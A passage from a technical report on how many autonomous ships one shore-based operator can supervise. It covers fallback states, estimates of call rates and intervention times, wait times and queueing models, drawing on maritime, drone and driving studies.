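If the deadline passes before the operator takes control, the ship has to do something by itself, such as stopping to wait for help, as in Veitch and colleagues' design. Rødseth and colleagues call this a minimum risk condition, and IMO calls it a fallback state. A good fallback state replaces a deadline of minutes with one of hours, which makes it much easier for one person to supervise several ships.

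Rødseth and colleagues avoided calling the fallback a "safe state" because a ship may not have one, for example when its engine has stopped at sea. Rødseth and Wennersberg later pointed out that even "minimum risk" overstates the requirement, which is only that the fallback should not create an intolerable risk.

In the head-on case, stopping gains little time. Even if the autonomous ship could stop dead at 2 miles, the other vessel, still doing 15 knots, would arrive in 8 minutes instead of 4, and a large cargo ship cannot stop nearly that quickly. A turn would be better, but choosing the turn may be the problem that led the software to request help.

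Near land, wind and current limit how long a ship can wait. A disabled ship drifting at 2 knots towards a coast 6 miles away will reach it in three hours, or in half an hour if the coast is 1 mile away. The *Viking Sky* nearly ran aground in this way. Under IMO's code, a ship in a fallback state should be able to drop its anchor automatically or by remote control, but an anchor is no use in deep water. Thrusters can hold a ship in position, but not during a blackout. Under the code, a ship may therefore need more than one independent fallback state at any time, depending on its risk assessment.

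The vessel could also make a short, cautious manoeuvre to give the operator more time. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that draws several possible paths through open water on a camera image. An AI model that interprets images and text then picks one or keeps the vessel where it is. The operator can take over with a joystick at any moment. In tests on 40 harbour scenes, the model's choices matched people's judgements more often than simple geometric rules did, and they kept the vessel further from fires. A trial on the water showed that the sequence from alert to human control worked. A loaded ocean ship has fewer such moves than a small harbour vessel, so the operator might not gain much time.

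A single failure, such as the loss of a satellite link, can also send several ships into fallback at once. EMSA, the European Union's maritime safety agency, lists two relevant risk controls: enough supervision capacity ashore, and enough capability for the whole fleet to enter minimum risk conditions. These depend on each other because every ship that stopped will need its operator when the link returns, and those closest to land cannot wait while the operator attends to the others.

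### Estimating how often a ship calls

The best source for call rates is the ship's operating log. The analyst counts the calls in each phase of the voyage and divides by the hours the ship spent in that phase. Under IMO's code, logs should be detailed enough to reconstruct the ship's operations, including the automation's decisions. The code also gives examples of events that should raise an alert, including entering a fallback state, losing a backup system, and being about to exceed the conditions a critical system was built for.

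However, the number of alerts can differ from the number of calls. The *Viking Sky*'s 18 oil alarms in one morning would have counted as one call, or perhaps none if the operator had dismissed them. The analyst should merge alerts that share a cause and leave out those that need no attention. The analyst should also count as calls the times the operator stepped in without an alert, which a list of alerts will not include.

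The code requires the data to be kept for at least 30 days. In that time the reference ship completes 7.2 voyages, with 648 hours at sea and 72 hours near the coast. It makes about 43 calls at sea and 144 near the coast. If calls come at random, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate at sea runs from one call every 21 hours to one every 11 hours. That is precise enough to estimate workload, but a month is far too short to estimate the rate of the rare and dangerous calls, so a company should keep its logs much longer than the minimum.

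Sorting hours only into "sea" and "coast" may be too crude. Rødseth and colleagues divided a return trip between the Norwegian ports of Orkanger and Trondheim into 20 legs and port operations, then grouped these into six types with similar conditions. An analyst could pool hours from different routes in the same way, as long as the ships and software are comparable.

A ship has no log for a new route, but the analyst can estimate how often it would meet other vessels from their recorded tracks. Under international rules, cargo ships above a certain size must carry an automatic identification system, which broadcasts their position, course and speed. The analyst can place an imaginary ship among these tracks and count how often another vessel would come too close. A simpler method is to multiply the density of traffic by the relative speed and by the width of the strip within which another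 ship counts as an encounter. With one ship per 1,000 square miles, a relative speed of 20 knots and a strip 2 miles wide, there are 0.04 encounters an hour, or one every 25 hours. If the density rises to one ship per 25 square miles and the other values stay the same, there are 1.6 an hour.

These are encounters, and most of them should not lead to a call. If one in five does, the intervals between calls are about 125 hours and 3 hours. The analyst can obtain that fraction only from trials or simulations of the software, and an error in it changes the call rate in proportion. If the fraction is actually two in five, the ship will call twice as often.

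Tracking data also tend to understate the number of conflicts. Officers on the recorded ships turned early to avoid each other, so the tracks show the passing distance after the turn. The analyst should project each ship's course from before the turn to estimate how close the ships would have come. Small craft without a tracking system do not appear in the data, and they are most common near the coast. Machinery faults, bad weather and lost links need separate estimates.

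### What a quiet log can prove

A ship that completes 1,000 hours at sea without a call may still average more than one call per 1,000 hours. If calls come independently at a steady rate of λ per hour, the probability of none in 1,000 hours is e^(−1,000λ). This falls to 5 per cent when λ is about 0.003, or one call per 333 hours. With 95 per cent confidence, the record therefore rules out only rates higher than about one call a fortnight.

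To show that a dangerous type of call occurs less than once in 10,000 hours, a company needs about 30,000 hours without one. That takes almost three and a half years with one ship continuously at sea, or four months with ten ships. Showing that the rate is below half that level takes twice as many hours. If even one such call occurs during that time, the company needs more hours still.

This uncertainty hardly matters for workload, but it does for safety. At one 10-minute call per 333 hours, the fan-out formula already gives about 2,000 ships per operator, far more than anyone would propose. But an operator with only six such ships could face a call every 56 hours, and the log would contain no information about what those calls are like or how long they can wait.

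The calculation also assumes that past hours resemble future ones. The call rate over a thousand calm summer hours is a poor guide to the rate in winter storms. If a software update changes which situations the ship refers to its operator, the count may have to start again. In its code, IMO asks companies to re-evaluate how they operate a ship after any software change, and this review should include the call rate.

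A company should treat warning times as cautiously as call rates, because the shortest warning matters more than the average. If 59 calls in a row all leave more than 8 minutes to respond, the company can be 95 per cent confident that no more than one call in twenty leaves less. The reference ship would need about 885 hours at sea to make that many calls. Even then, a call with less than 8 minutes' warning could come as often as once every 300 hours, or once every 50 hours for an operator with six ships.

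## Measuring how long one intervention takes

The reference ship's ten-minute call is an assumption. A company has to measure interaction time on its own ships, and the result depends on when it starts and stops timing. An operator may click on a new route within seconds, but the ship then needs minutes to turn, and the other vessel can remain a concern for much longer.

### The steps of an intervention

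When a ship calls about a vessel on a collision course, its operator has to:

1. notice the call
2. regain the picture, by working out where both vessels are heading and what the software has already tried
3. decide what to do
4. give the command
5. watch until the other vessel is past and clear

Olsen and Wood's list of the parts of an interaction covers steps like the first four but omits watching, because a user who had sent one robot across the maze could turn to the next robot immediately.

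Hochgeschurz, Dalinger and Motz (2021), in *Modelling the Processes of Taking Over the Watch*, describe a more detailed sequence for a ship whose software can keep watch alone for up to eight hours while the officer does something else on board. They interviewed four experienced officers about existing procedures, including how a watch officer calls the captain to the bridge, then adapted those procedures in workshops with the software's developers. In an unexpected takeover, the officer logs in and takes control early. The system then displays the threatening vessel, nearby hazards and the room available, and suggests a manoeuvre that the officer can accept, change or reject. Afterwards, the officer can review the manoeuvre and, once the ship is back within its limits, return the watch to the software. The researchers did not time these steps, but their sequence would make a good recording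 sheet, since an observer could otherwise easily forget to time the review and the return of control.

A step in an intervention can take up different amounts of the operator's time and the ship's. If an operator notices a call after three minutes, the ship has waited three minutes, but the operator was free to do other work, so the delay does not add to the interaction time. Regaining situation awareness, deciding and issuing commands occupy the operator fully. Watching is harder to classify and is often the longest step.

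### Waiting for the other vessel to pass

Under the international collision regulations, an officer who acts to avoid a collision must keep checking that the action is working until the other vessel is finally past and clear. Suppose an autonomous ship and another vessel approach head-on at 15 knots each, and the operator takes a few seconds to order a turn when they are 2 miles apart. They pass each other about four minutes later and are 2 miles apart again four minutes after that. If the autonomous ship is instead overtaking a vessel doing 10 knots on the same course, the command still takes a few seconds, but getting from 2 miles behind the vessel to 2 miles ahead takes 48 minutes.

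A large ship also responds slowly. If its heading hardly changes in the first minute and then swings by 15 degrees a minute, a 30-degree turn takes three minutes. In the head-on case, that is three-quarters of the time before the ships pass. Until the turn is well under way, the operator cannot tell whether it will be enough, or whether the other vessel is about to turn the same way, so this is a bad time to start work on another ship.

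The reference ship's ten minutes could consist of two minutes to understand the situation, decide and command, and then the eight minutes of watching in the head-on case. An operator who only glances at the ship for 20 seconds every two minutes while it passes would be busy for 3 minutes 20 seconds in total, which would raise fan-out near the coast from three ships to nine. But the gaps between glances last only 1 minute 40 seconds, which is too short to deal with a similar call from another ship. An analyst should record the watching separately, and count all of it as interaction time unless operators have shown that they can use the gaps.

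### How long people take to assume control

Most published maritime figures cover only the first part of an intervention, up to the point where someone is ready to act or takes control.

In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025) treated an ordinary ship as autonomous from its captain's point of view, since it sails without the captain's involvement until a junior officer calls for help. Forty-seven qualified captains completed their online questionnaire. Of these, 38 had answered emergency calls to the bridge, about 11 times each on average. The captains estimated that reaching the bridge and understanding the situation well enough to make decisions took them 2.9 minutes in an emergency and 6.1 minutes for a routine call. More experienced captains did not give shorter estimates.

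Wróbel and colleagues also asked about particular incidents and how much time had been available, which they called the time budget. In their most recent emergency, the captains took an average of 3.2 minutes to understand the situation and take control, out of 10.3 minutes available. In their most stressful one, they took 3.1 minutes out of 8.1, which left five minutes to decide, give orders and wait for the ship to respond. The longest estimate for an emergency was 10 minutes, longer than the average time budget in the stressful incidents. Nine captains said they needed five minutes, in which a ship at 18 knots covers 1.5 nautical miles.

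The captains gave these figures from memory, and only 37 answered every question. The figures also include the walk to the bridge, which an operator ashore does not have to make. But the captains had an officer waiting to brief them, while an operator ashore may have only alarms and messages. For the most stressful calls, 27 of 37 captains rated the officer's handover as effective, but only 18 said the same of the bridge's alarms and messages. It is unclear, then, whether a shore centre would be faster, and subtracting a minute or two for the walk would be a guess.

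The captains took almost the same time whether the call was typical or unusually stressful. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that captains hurry to the bridge and judge the urgency only when they get there. An operator who receives calls from two ships may likewise have to spend time on both before knowing which one can wait.

Experiments with people already at the controls give shorter times. Christensen and colleagues cite Shyshova and colleagues (2024), whose first results for highly automated inland vessels suggest takeover times of more than 20 seconds even in simplified scenarios, so 20 seconds is better read as a minimum than as a typical value for a ship in traffic. Takeover times for cars are shorter. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, report that average times range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an overall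 mean of 2.72 seconds. These figures are a poor guide for shipping companies because a driver is already looking through the windscreen of the only vehicle involved.

A takeover time is useful for checking response deadlines, provided the analyst adds the time to decide and give the command. It is unsuitable as the interaction time in the fan-out formula because most of the operator's work comes after the takeover. For the reference ship near the coast, using 20 seconds as the interaction time would give 90 ships per operator instead of 3.

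### Combining different kinds of call

Some calls need a brief confirmation and others a long manoeuvre, so the analyst has to average them. The average should weight each kind of call by its rate, r, which is how often one ship makes that kind of call:

mean IT = (r₁ × IT₁ + r₂ × IT₂ + …) / (r₁ + r₂ + …)

Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) used this method in *FleetScape* to choose fleet sizes for a drone experiment. Pilots wore a mixed-reality headset that displayed a miniature city, in which simulated drones inspected the outside of five buildings. The drones flew themselves, but a pilot had to launch them after charging, could send them to a different part of a building, and took manual control after a collision warning or a loss of satellite positioning. The interaction times came from trials with three pilots, and the rates came from the experiment's design.

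| Intervention | Time | Interval per drone | Share of pilot's time per drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | 5 s | 526 s | 1.0% |
| Replanning | 50.94 s | 1,050 s | 4.9% |
| Manual control | 38.08 s | 1,050 s | 3.6% |

The weighted mean is about 24.8 seconds, and each drone needs an intervention every 263 seconds. Dividing the interval by the mean gives a fan-out of 10.6. A simple average of the three times would be 31.3 seconds, which gives a fan-out of 8.4, because it weights launches the same as each of the other two interventions even though launches make up half of the total.

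Xu and colleagues then gave six experienced pilots 5, 10 and 15 drones in seven-minute sessions. The average number of inspection points per drone was 39.6 with five drones, 38.2 with ten and 32.1 with fifteen, so the drones stayed productive up to about the predicted number. Xu and colleagues also paused the simulation to ask the pilots which drones had stopped, why, and which would stop next. But the average score on these questions, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.86 with five drones to 0.63 with ten. These figures are rough because there were only six pilots. For supervising ships, knowing each vessel's condition matters more than the number of points inspected.

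One reason for the drop may be that the calculation includes no time for checking drones that need no intervention. It does include five seconds for understanding the situation when a pilot launches a drone or takes manual control. One pilot described running repeatedly through a mental checklist of batteries, audio warnings and finished surfaces. Xu and colleagues call 10.6 an upper bound and consider five to ten drones a more practical range. They also expect the figure to be lower outside the simulator, where delayed signals and poor video would lengthen the interventions.

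The same method works for ships, using call rates from their logs. Suppose the reference ship's 20 calls near the coast consist of ten confirmations of 3 minutes, eight traffic problems of 15 minutes and two equipment faults of 25 minutes. The weighted mean is 10 minutes, as before. If a software update then removes the need for the ten confirmations, the mean rises to 17 minutes. The operator's total work nevertheless falls from 200 minutes to 170, because the ship now calls once an hour instead of every half hour, and fan-out rises from 3 to 3.5. Interaction time can therefore be misleading without the call rate from the same period.

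### One long incident among many short calls

Even a correctly weighted mean can obscure the calls that cause the most trouble. Suppose an operator handles fifty calls of ten minutes each and one incident that lasts two hours. The mean rises from 10 minutes to about 12, and fan-out for the reference ship at sea falls from 90 to 74, a change that would not affect planning.

But for two hours the operator cannot help any other ship. With three reference ships near the coast, the other two would normally make eight calls in that time. With six ships at sea, there is about an even chance that at least one of the other five will call.

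The two-hour incident affects waiting much more than it affects the mean. A call that arrives at a random moment is 12 times as likely to fall within the incident as within any particular ten-minute call. A call that arrives during the incident also waits 12 times as long on average, an hour instead of five minutes. The incident therefore causes as much waiting as 144 ordinary calls, about three-quarters of the total in this example. For calls that find the operator busy, the average wait rises from 5 minutes to almost 16, not counting the time ships spend waiting behind each other.

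An analyst should therefore keep the individual durations and report the longest ones alongside the mean. The median would not show the incident, because it is 10 minutes with or without it.

The long incident may also be missing from the data. If one call in 51 is a long incident, a log of fifty calls, about as many as the reference ship makes in two voyages, has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. A fire or a grounding would be far rarer.

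Asking experienced people does not necessarily fill the gap. When Wróbel and colleagues interviewed captains, nobody mentioned fire among the most common reasons for a call to the bridge. It came up only when the captains were asked about the most stressful call. An analyst who interviews operators should ask directly about the worst incidents, then add these to the calculation as a separate kind of call. The analyst can estimate their rate from accident records and their duration from simulator exercises. Both estimates will be uncertain, so it makes sense to calculate the result with a range of values.

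A company can reduce the time an operator spends on long incidents by handing them to someone else, as MUNIN planned to do with its shore-based captain. If the operator works on the two-hour incident for 10 minutes and spends 5 minutes briefing a colleague, the incident counts as a 15-minute interaction for the operator. The staffing plan still has to include the colleague's time.

### Errors that make interventions look shorter

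The times of mouse clicks and commands are the easiest data to collect, but they leave out most of the operator's work. An operator may study a ship's situation for three minutes and then accept the suggested route with one click, which the system would log as an interaction of about a second. If the operator decides that the ship needs no help, the system may log nothing.

Olsen and Goodrich noted that eye-tracking equipment can reveal some of this mental work but is hard to use in many workplaces. They also proposed an indirect method, which is to give the user a second task, such as mental arithmetic, and estimate from their performance what fraction of their time is free (FT). Interaction time is then:

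IT = NT × (1 − FT) / FT

For the reference ship near the coast, neglect time is 20 minutes. If its operator is free two-thirds of the time, the interaction time is 10 minutes. At sea, the method is too sensitive to small errors in the estimate of free time to be useful. The operator is free 98.9 per cent of the time, and an estimate of 97.9 per cent would nearly double the interaction time, to 19 minutes. Olsen and Goodrich cautioned that performance on a second task is only a proxy for free time, so an error of one percentage point is easy to make.

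Experiments also tend to use alert participants who know that something is about to happen. In the driving simulator study in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each participant had ten minutes of practice and then nine takeovers, with each request arriving 30 to 60 seconds after the automation took over. This schedule is an efficient way to collect takeover data, but it gives participants no time to lose interest. In the ship simulator study *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels*, participants monitored passively for either 5 or 30 minutes before they had to intervene. Even 30 minutes is short compared with the two and a half hours between calls for an operator with six reference ships at sea.

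Participants with nothing else to do may also perform better than an operator who has to break off other work. *Situation Awareness in RTO* (2026), a study of remote train operation, found that a supplementary task made operators worse at recognising why the system had asked them to take over. But the same operators scored higher on a general test of situation awareness, perhaps because the extra task kept them alert. Extra work may therefore help an operator stay awake but slow the start of an intervention. A timing trial for a centre with several ships should have participants look after the other ships too.

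Finally, trials often stop timing before the operator has finished. The operator may still have to speak to the other vessel by radio, inform a coastal authority and write up what happened. In the planned takeovers that Hochgeschurz and colleagues describe, the officer completes checklists and log entries before taking control. In an unexpected takeover, the officer leaves most of this paperwork until the danger has passed. A measurement that ends at the takeover would therefore include the paperwork for a planned takeover but miss most of it for an unexpected one.

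If recording each call takes three minutes, the reference ship's interaction time near the coast rises from 10 minutes to 13, and fan-out falls from three ships to two. An operator can interrupt a log entry to answer another call, so logging need not make a ship wait, but the operator must still finish the entry during the watch. The operator cannot, however, postpone a radio conversation with a ship on a collision course.

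## Adding the time a ship waits unnoticed

The formula NT/IT + 1 leaves out any delay before the operator attends to a ship that needs help. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added such delays to the fan-out formula as a wait time, WT:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

### Three kinds of waiting

Suppose one ship needs help at 12:00 and another at 12:04, and the operator spends ten minutes on each. The first ship remains in difficulty while the operator works on it, and Cummings and Mitchell call this time the wait during the interaction. The second ship waits in the queue for six minutes, until 12:10. The operator finishes with both at 12:20. A third ship begins to drift off its route at that moment, but the operator does not notice until 12:35. That ship has waited 15 minutes because the operator lost awareness of its condition.

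Wait time (WT) includes the time a vehicle spends in the queue and the time it waits because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. It excludes waiting during an interaction, which is already part of the interaction time. Cummings and Mitchell add WT to the interaction time because the vehicle needs the operator's help during both.

### An experiment with four drones

To find out how long vehicles wait, Cummings and Mitchell asked 12 people to supervise four simulated drones on a mission to destroy air defences. The drones followed planned routes by themselves. Participants had to change the routes when targets or threats changed, make sure that each drone armed and fired within a short time window, and answer questions from a commander. They had one of four kinds of decision support:

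- a table of targets and times
- a coloured timeline with the same information
- the timeline, with warnings of busy periods ahead and suggestions for avoiding them
- the timeline, with software that armed and fired the weapons unless the participant cancelled within 30 seconds

Each participant completed two 30-minute sessions, one with 7 events that required replanning and one with 13. The average waits were:

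| Kind of wait | Average | Range |
|---|---|---|
| During the interaction | 81.5 s | 19–299 s |
| In the queue | 35.0 s | 0–182 s |
| Lost awareness | 263.7 s | 10–831 s |

Lost awareness accounted for 63 per cent of the waiting in the quieter sessions and 72 per cent in the busier ones. Using data from the busier sessions, Cummings and Mitchell found that including the waits lowered the predicted number of drones per person by 36 to 67 per cent, depending on the decision support.

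The smallest drop, 36 per cent, was for the software that fired by itself. This version most resembles Porathe's alarm screen, on which a ship's manoeuvre goes ahead unless the operator intervenes. Automating the routine actions therefore shortened the waiting but did not eliminate it.

The warnings of busy periods had the opposite of their intended effect. Participants kept trying to move deadlines far ahead in the schedule while drones that needed immediate help went without it. A shore centre that forecasts its operators' workload could distract them in the same way.

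The exact percentages are weak evidence because only three people used each kind of decision support. Lost awareness did not differ significantly overall between the four kinds, although it did between the quieter and busier sessions. The simulation also compressed a mission of several hours into 30 minutes. Even in the quieter sessions, participants had to replan about every four minutes.

*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005), an earlier report on the same experiment, shows that "lost awareness" was partly a leftover category. When a drone needed help, the researchers counted any delay as lost awareness unless the participant was working on that drone, or was busy with another and then turned to it quickly. One overloaded participant gave up on a drone's remaining targets and left it circling for more than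 seven minutes while keeping two others on schedule. A delay like this may reflect a decision to sacrifice one drone, which better displays would not prevent.

The researchers also added a fixed 30 seconds of waiting for each missed target and 45 seconds for each missed damage check. They found a strong correlation of −0.89 between lost-awareness waits and performance scores, but the two measures were bound to be related to some extent because a missed target both lengthened the wait and lowered the score.

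### Waits per call and waits per voyage

The results in Mitchell and colleagues indicate that the average of 263.7 seconds reported by Cummings and Mitchell is the total time lost through lack of awareness in a half-hour session. Cummings and Mitchell present it in a way that makes it look like the delay before a participant noticed each problem. Each session had 19 targets and an average of ten replanning events, so the time lost was only about nine seconds per target or event.

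Neglect time and interaction time are averages per cycle, but Cummings and Mitchell define WT as a sum of separate waits. If the sum covers a whole mission, a longer mission gives a lower fan-out even when nothing else changes. The reference ship makes 20 calls near the coast. If each waits five minutes, the summed WT is 100 minutes and fan-out is 1.2. With twice as many hours near the coast, the summed WT would be 200 minutes and fan-out would be 1.1. The correct WT in both cases is the five-minute wait per call, which gives a fan-out of 2.3.

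### When the wait depends on the number of ships

The formula is also circular, because it uses the wait time to calculate the number of ships, and ships wait longer in the queue when the operator has more of them.

One way around this is to guess a number of ships and check it against the formula. Suppose coastal calls come at random, each takes exactly ten minutes, and the operator notices all of them immediately. A queueing calculation gives an average wait of about 2 minutes with two ships and 6 minutes with three. The formula gives 2.7 ships for the 2-minute wait, so two are acceptable, but only 2.3 for the 6-minute wait, so three are too many.

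Adding queueing delays to interaction time also counts some of the operator's work twice. While the second ship waits, the operator is working on the first, and the first ship's interaction time already includes that work. With three coastal ships and a five-minute wait, each ship needs 10 minutes of attention in a 35-minute cycle. The operator is busy for 30 of those 35 minutes and could, in principle, handle all three.

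The formula nevertheless gives 2.3 ships because it calculates the number at which, on average, one ship is waiting or receiving help at any moment. A company might reasonably adopt this number as a service standard, but it is not the point at which the operator runs out of time.

Cummings and Mitchell intended their formula as an upper limit, not an exact prediction of how many vehicles a person could control. When Crandall and Cummings tried it on their maze robots, its estimates varied less with the number of robots supplied than those from NT/IT + 1. But the estimates were lower than the four to six robots with which people did best, so the formula did not give an upper limit in this case. Counting queueing delays twice may partly explain the low estimates.

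### A five-minute wait for the reference ship

With an average wait of five minutes, the reference ship's fan-out falls from 3 to 2.3 near the coast and from 90 to about 60 at sea. Longer waits lower it further:

| Average wait | Fan-out near the coast | Fan-out at sea |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 90 |
| 5 minutes | 2.3 | 60.3 |
| 10 minutes | 2.0 | 45.5 |
| 20 minutes | 1.7 | 30.7 |

These figures assume that each ship runs for its full neglect time after the operator has finished with it. That assumption fits a robot that waits for its next command. If passing traffic prompts the calls, they come every 30 minutes near the coast, however late the operator handled the last one. The five-minute wait then shortens the neglect time to 15 minutes, and fan-out is exactly 2.

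Near the coast, an operator should have one or two ships whichever wait is correct. The result at sea depends almost entirely on the wait, which nobody has measured under the right conditions. Using five minutes for both phases assumes that an operator notices a call after hours of quiet as quickly as one that comes a few minutes after the last.

Participants in the drone experiment lost less time through lack of awareness when they had fewer events to deal with. *Modeling Workload Impact* (Donmez, Nehme and Cummings, 2010) also found that delays from inattention were longer when operators were busier. However, the much lighter workload of an ocean watch may not make the wait even shorter. Mitchell and colleagues note that people can lose awareness through boredom and complacency as well as through overload. An operator with six reference ships at sea waits two and a half hours between calls,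 compared with about four minutes between replanning events in the quieter drone sessions.

An operator with 60 ships at sea would get four calls an hour. That would leave little time for boredom, but calls would often have to queue. A wait measured with six ships is therefore a poor guide to the wait with 60.

The formula also barely reflects how much harm a wait does. Mitchell and colleagues point out that a delay does little harm while there is slack in the plan but may do a great deal once the slack has gone. For a ship, the slack runs out at the response deadline. In the earlier example of two ships meeting head-on at 15 knots each, the operator had eight minutes. A five-minute wait leaves three minutes to understand the situation and act, while a nine-minute wait misses the deadline. Yet increasing the average wait from five minutes to nine reduces fan-out at sea only from 60 ships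 to 48.

Harm can also occur with hardly any waiting. In the drone experiment, participants sometimes fired on targets they had orders to leave alone, or let the software do so. Arming and firing each took three to seven seconds, so such a mistake added only seconds to the recorded wait. The equivalent at sea would be letting the software turn a ship the wrong way.

### Alerts and silent failures

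How long a ship waits unnoticed depends largely on whether it raises an alert. If it sounds an alarm, an operator who is awake and at the desk should notice within seconds, and the ship will spend most of any further wait in the queue. Operators can still miss a written message. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a drone that keeps flying after a fault has made it useless for the rest of its mission, because nobody has read its report of the fault.

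A silent failure continues until the operator looks at the ship and recognises the problem. Cummings and Mitchell describe a navigation system that gradually loses accuracy. The operator may look at the display several times before the error is large enough to see.

Suppose the operator checks every ship once every ten minutes and always recognises a problem at first sight. A silent failure then waits five minutes on average and ten at most. With six ships and 20 seconds per check, the checks take up 20 per cent of the operator's time, three times as much as answering the ships' calls at sea. Neither fan-out formula includes the time spent on these checks.

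The same routine is impossible with 60 ships. It would require 360 checks an hour, but the ships' calls would take up 40 minutes of each hour, leaving the operator just over three seconds for each check. The formula's result of 60 ships is therefore inconsistent with the five-minute wait used to calculate it, unless the ships can report nearly all of their own problems.

An average that combines alerts and silent failures can also be misleading. If the operator answers nine calls in ten immediately and the tenth is a silent failure that goes unnoticed for 50 minutes, the average wait is also five minutes. The formula again gives 60 ships, although 50 minutes is far too long for many problems a ship may have. Analysts should record alerts and silent failures separately and compare each with its own response deadline.

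### Measuring attention separately

Crandall and Cummings proposed measuring how well operators divide their attention as a separate part of the system's performance. Interaction time and neglect time do not show whether the operator turned to the right robot at the right time. To assess this, they suggested measuring how long people take to choose the next robot, how often they make the best choice, and how long robots wait because nobody has noticed a problem. They regarded time in the queue as dependent on the robots, the interactions and the operator's choices.

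Separating the time a ship waits for a busy operator from the time it waits unnoticed helps a company decide what to improve. If ships wait because calls take too long, better controls may help. If they wait while the operator is free, the company needs better alerts or a better routine for checking ships, and faster controls would make little difference.

*A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems* (Crandall, Cummings and Nehme, 2009) describes a simulation based on these ideas. The simulation uses records of how a vehicle behaves while the operator is attending to it, how it behaves when left alone, how long the operator takes to turn to another vehicle, and which vehicle the operator chooses. It selects a delay from the records and lets all the vehicles continue for that long. It then selects a vehicle, simulates an interaction with it while the others carry on, and repeats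 the process. Queues form as the simulation runs, so the analyst does not have to guess the wait time in advance.

The researchers tested the model with 64 people, who each sent teams of two, four, six and eight simulated vehicles into a building to collect objects. They built the model from the results of the 16 who used basic software. They then predicted how the other 48 would perform with software that helped them identify objects, let idle vehicles choose their own destinations, or did both. Most predictions fell within the 95 per cent confidence intervals of the observed results.

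In one exception, people with two vehicles lost more of them than predicted when idle vehicles could choose their own destinations. The researchers suggested, without direct evidence, that these people may have trusted the automation too much. The model does not account for this, and the omission would also matter at sea, where an operator who trusts a quiet ship may check it less often.

The model also needs data from many interactions, and its records do not show why an operator was slow to turn to the next vehicle. The operator may have been deciding which vehicle to help or monitoring vehicles that needed no help. For six ships at sea, ordinary monitoring would take up almost all of the two and a half hours between calls, so a five-minute failure to notice a problem would be hard to detect in the records.

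A shore centre can avoid this by timing each delay from the moment the problem began. For an alert, the system can record when it appeared and when the operator first attended to that ship. Subtracting any time the operator spent on other ships in between leaves the time the alert went unanswered while the operator was free. For a silent failure, someone has to work out afterwards when the first sign appeared on the operator's screen. The average delay will be too short if it leaves out problems that ended before anyone noticed them.

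## Modelling the operator as a queue

The extended fan-out formula takes wait time as an input. A queueing model calculates the part of that time that ships spend waiting for a busy operator. Ships call at irregular times and the operator handles one call at a time, so some ships have to wait. The model also shows how much the waits vary, so an analyst can estimate how many calls will miss their deadlines.

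### Why a small fleet needs its own model

A queue has an arrival rate, the number of calls per hour, and a service rate, the number of calls the operator could complete in an hour of continuous work. If calls take ten minutes on average, the service rate is six an hour. As long as the operator can keep up, utilisation, the share of time the operator is busy, is the arrival rate divided by the service rate. Four calls an hour would keep this operator busy 67 per cent of the time.

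The simplest queueing models assume that new calls arrive at the same rate however many callers are waiting. This is reasonable for a bank with thousands of customers, but not for an operator with three ships. If two ships already need help, only the third can make a new call.

Factories have the same problem when one mechanic looks after a few machines, because a stopped machine cannot break down again until the mechanic repairs it. The machine-repair model, or finite-source queue, therefore lowers the arrival rate as more machines stop.

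The difference is large for reference ships near the coast. Each runs for an average of 20 minutes between calls, so three running ships make nine calls an hour, and the operator can complete only six. If calls kept arriving at that rate, the queue would grow without limit. In the finite-source model, at most two ships can wait while the operator helps the third.

### Three ships near the coast

Suppose the 20 minutes alone and the 10 minutes of service are averages, and actual times follow an exponential distribution, which has many short values and a few long ones. About 37 per cent of calls then take longer than the average, and 5 per cent take more than half an hour. This distribution also simplifies the calculation, because the expected time remaining on a call is always 10 minutes, however long it has already lasted.

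When no ship needs help, the three ships together make nine calls an hour. When one needs help, the other two make six, and when two need help, the third makes three. The operator completes six calls an hour whenever there is work to do.

Over a long period, the number of ships needing help must rise from none to one as often as it falls from one to none. The operator must therefore spend 9/6, or 1.5, times as long with one ship needing help as with none. By the same reasoning, two ships need help for as long as one does (6/6), and three need help for half as long as two do (3/6). The times are in the proportions 1 : 1.5 : 1.5 : 0.75, which gives:

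| Ships needing help | Share of time | Calls per hour at such times | Share of all calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 9 | 40% |
| 1 | 32% | 6 | 40% |
| 2 | 32% | 3 | 20% |
| 3 | 16% | 0 | 0% |

With N ships, the share of time that n of them need help is proportional to N!/(N − n)! × rⁿ, where r is the average service time divided by the average time a ship runs alone. Here r is 0.5.

The operator is free 21 per cent of the time, so utilisation is 79 per cent. The operator answers 40 per cent of calls immediately. Another 40 per cent arrive with one ship ahead of them and wait an average of 10 minutes, and the remaining 20 per cent arrive with two ships ahead and wait an average of 20 minutes. The average wait across all calls is 8 minutes, and about 40 per cent of calls wait more than 6 minutes.

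With two ships, utilisation falls to 60 per cent. The operator is already busy when one in three calls arrives, the average wait is 3.3 minutes, and 18 per cent of calls wait more than 6 minutes.

According to the basic fan-out formula, one operator can handle exactly three of these ships, staying busy all the time and keeping none of them waiting. In the queueing model, the operator is free a fifth of the time, yet each ship spends 18 of every 38 minutes waiting for help or receiving it. The operator is free only when no ship needs help, and this time is not spare capacity, since waiting is the only reason the ships call less often. The operator completes 4.7 calls an hour instead of the 6 that the fan-out schedule requires.

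These waits also depend on how much call lengths vary. The earlier calculation, with calls of exactly ten minutes, gave average waits of only about 2 minutes with two ships and 6 minutes with three.

### Calls that do not wait their turn

A ship waiting for the operator's help with one nearby vessel can encounter another, whereas a stopped machine cannot break down again. Nehme (2009), in *Modeling Human Supervisory Control in Heterogeneous Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, treats these cases separately. Some events occur only after the operator has dealt with an earlier one. For example, a drone that has photographed a target does not fly on to photograph the next until someone has examined the first picture. Other events, such as a new threat on the drone's route, occur whether or not the operator has dealt with earlier ones.

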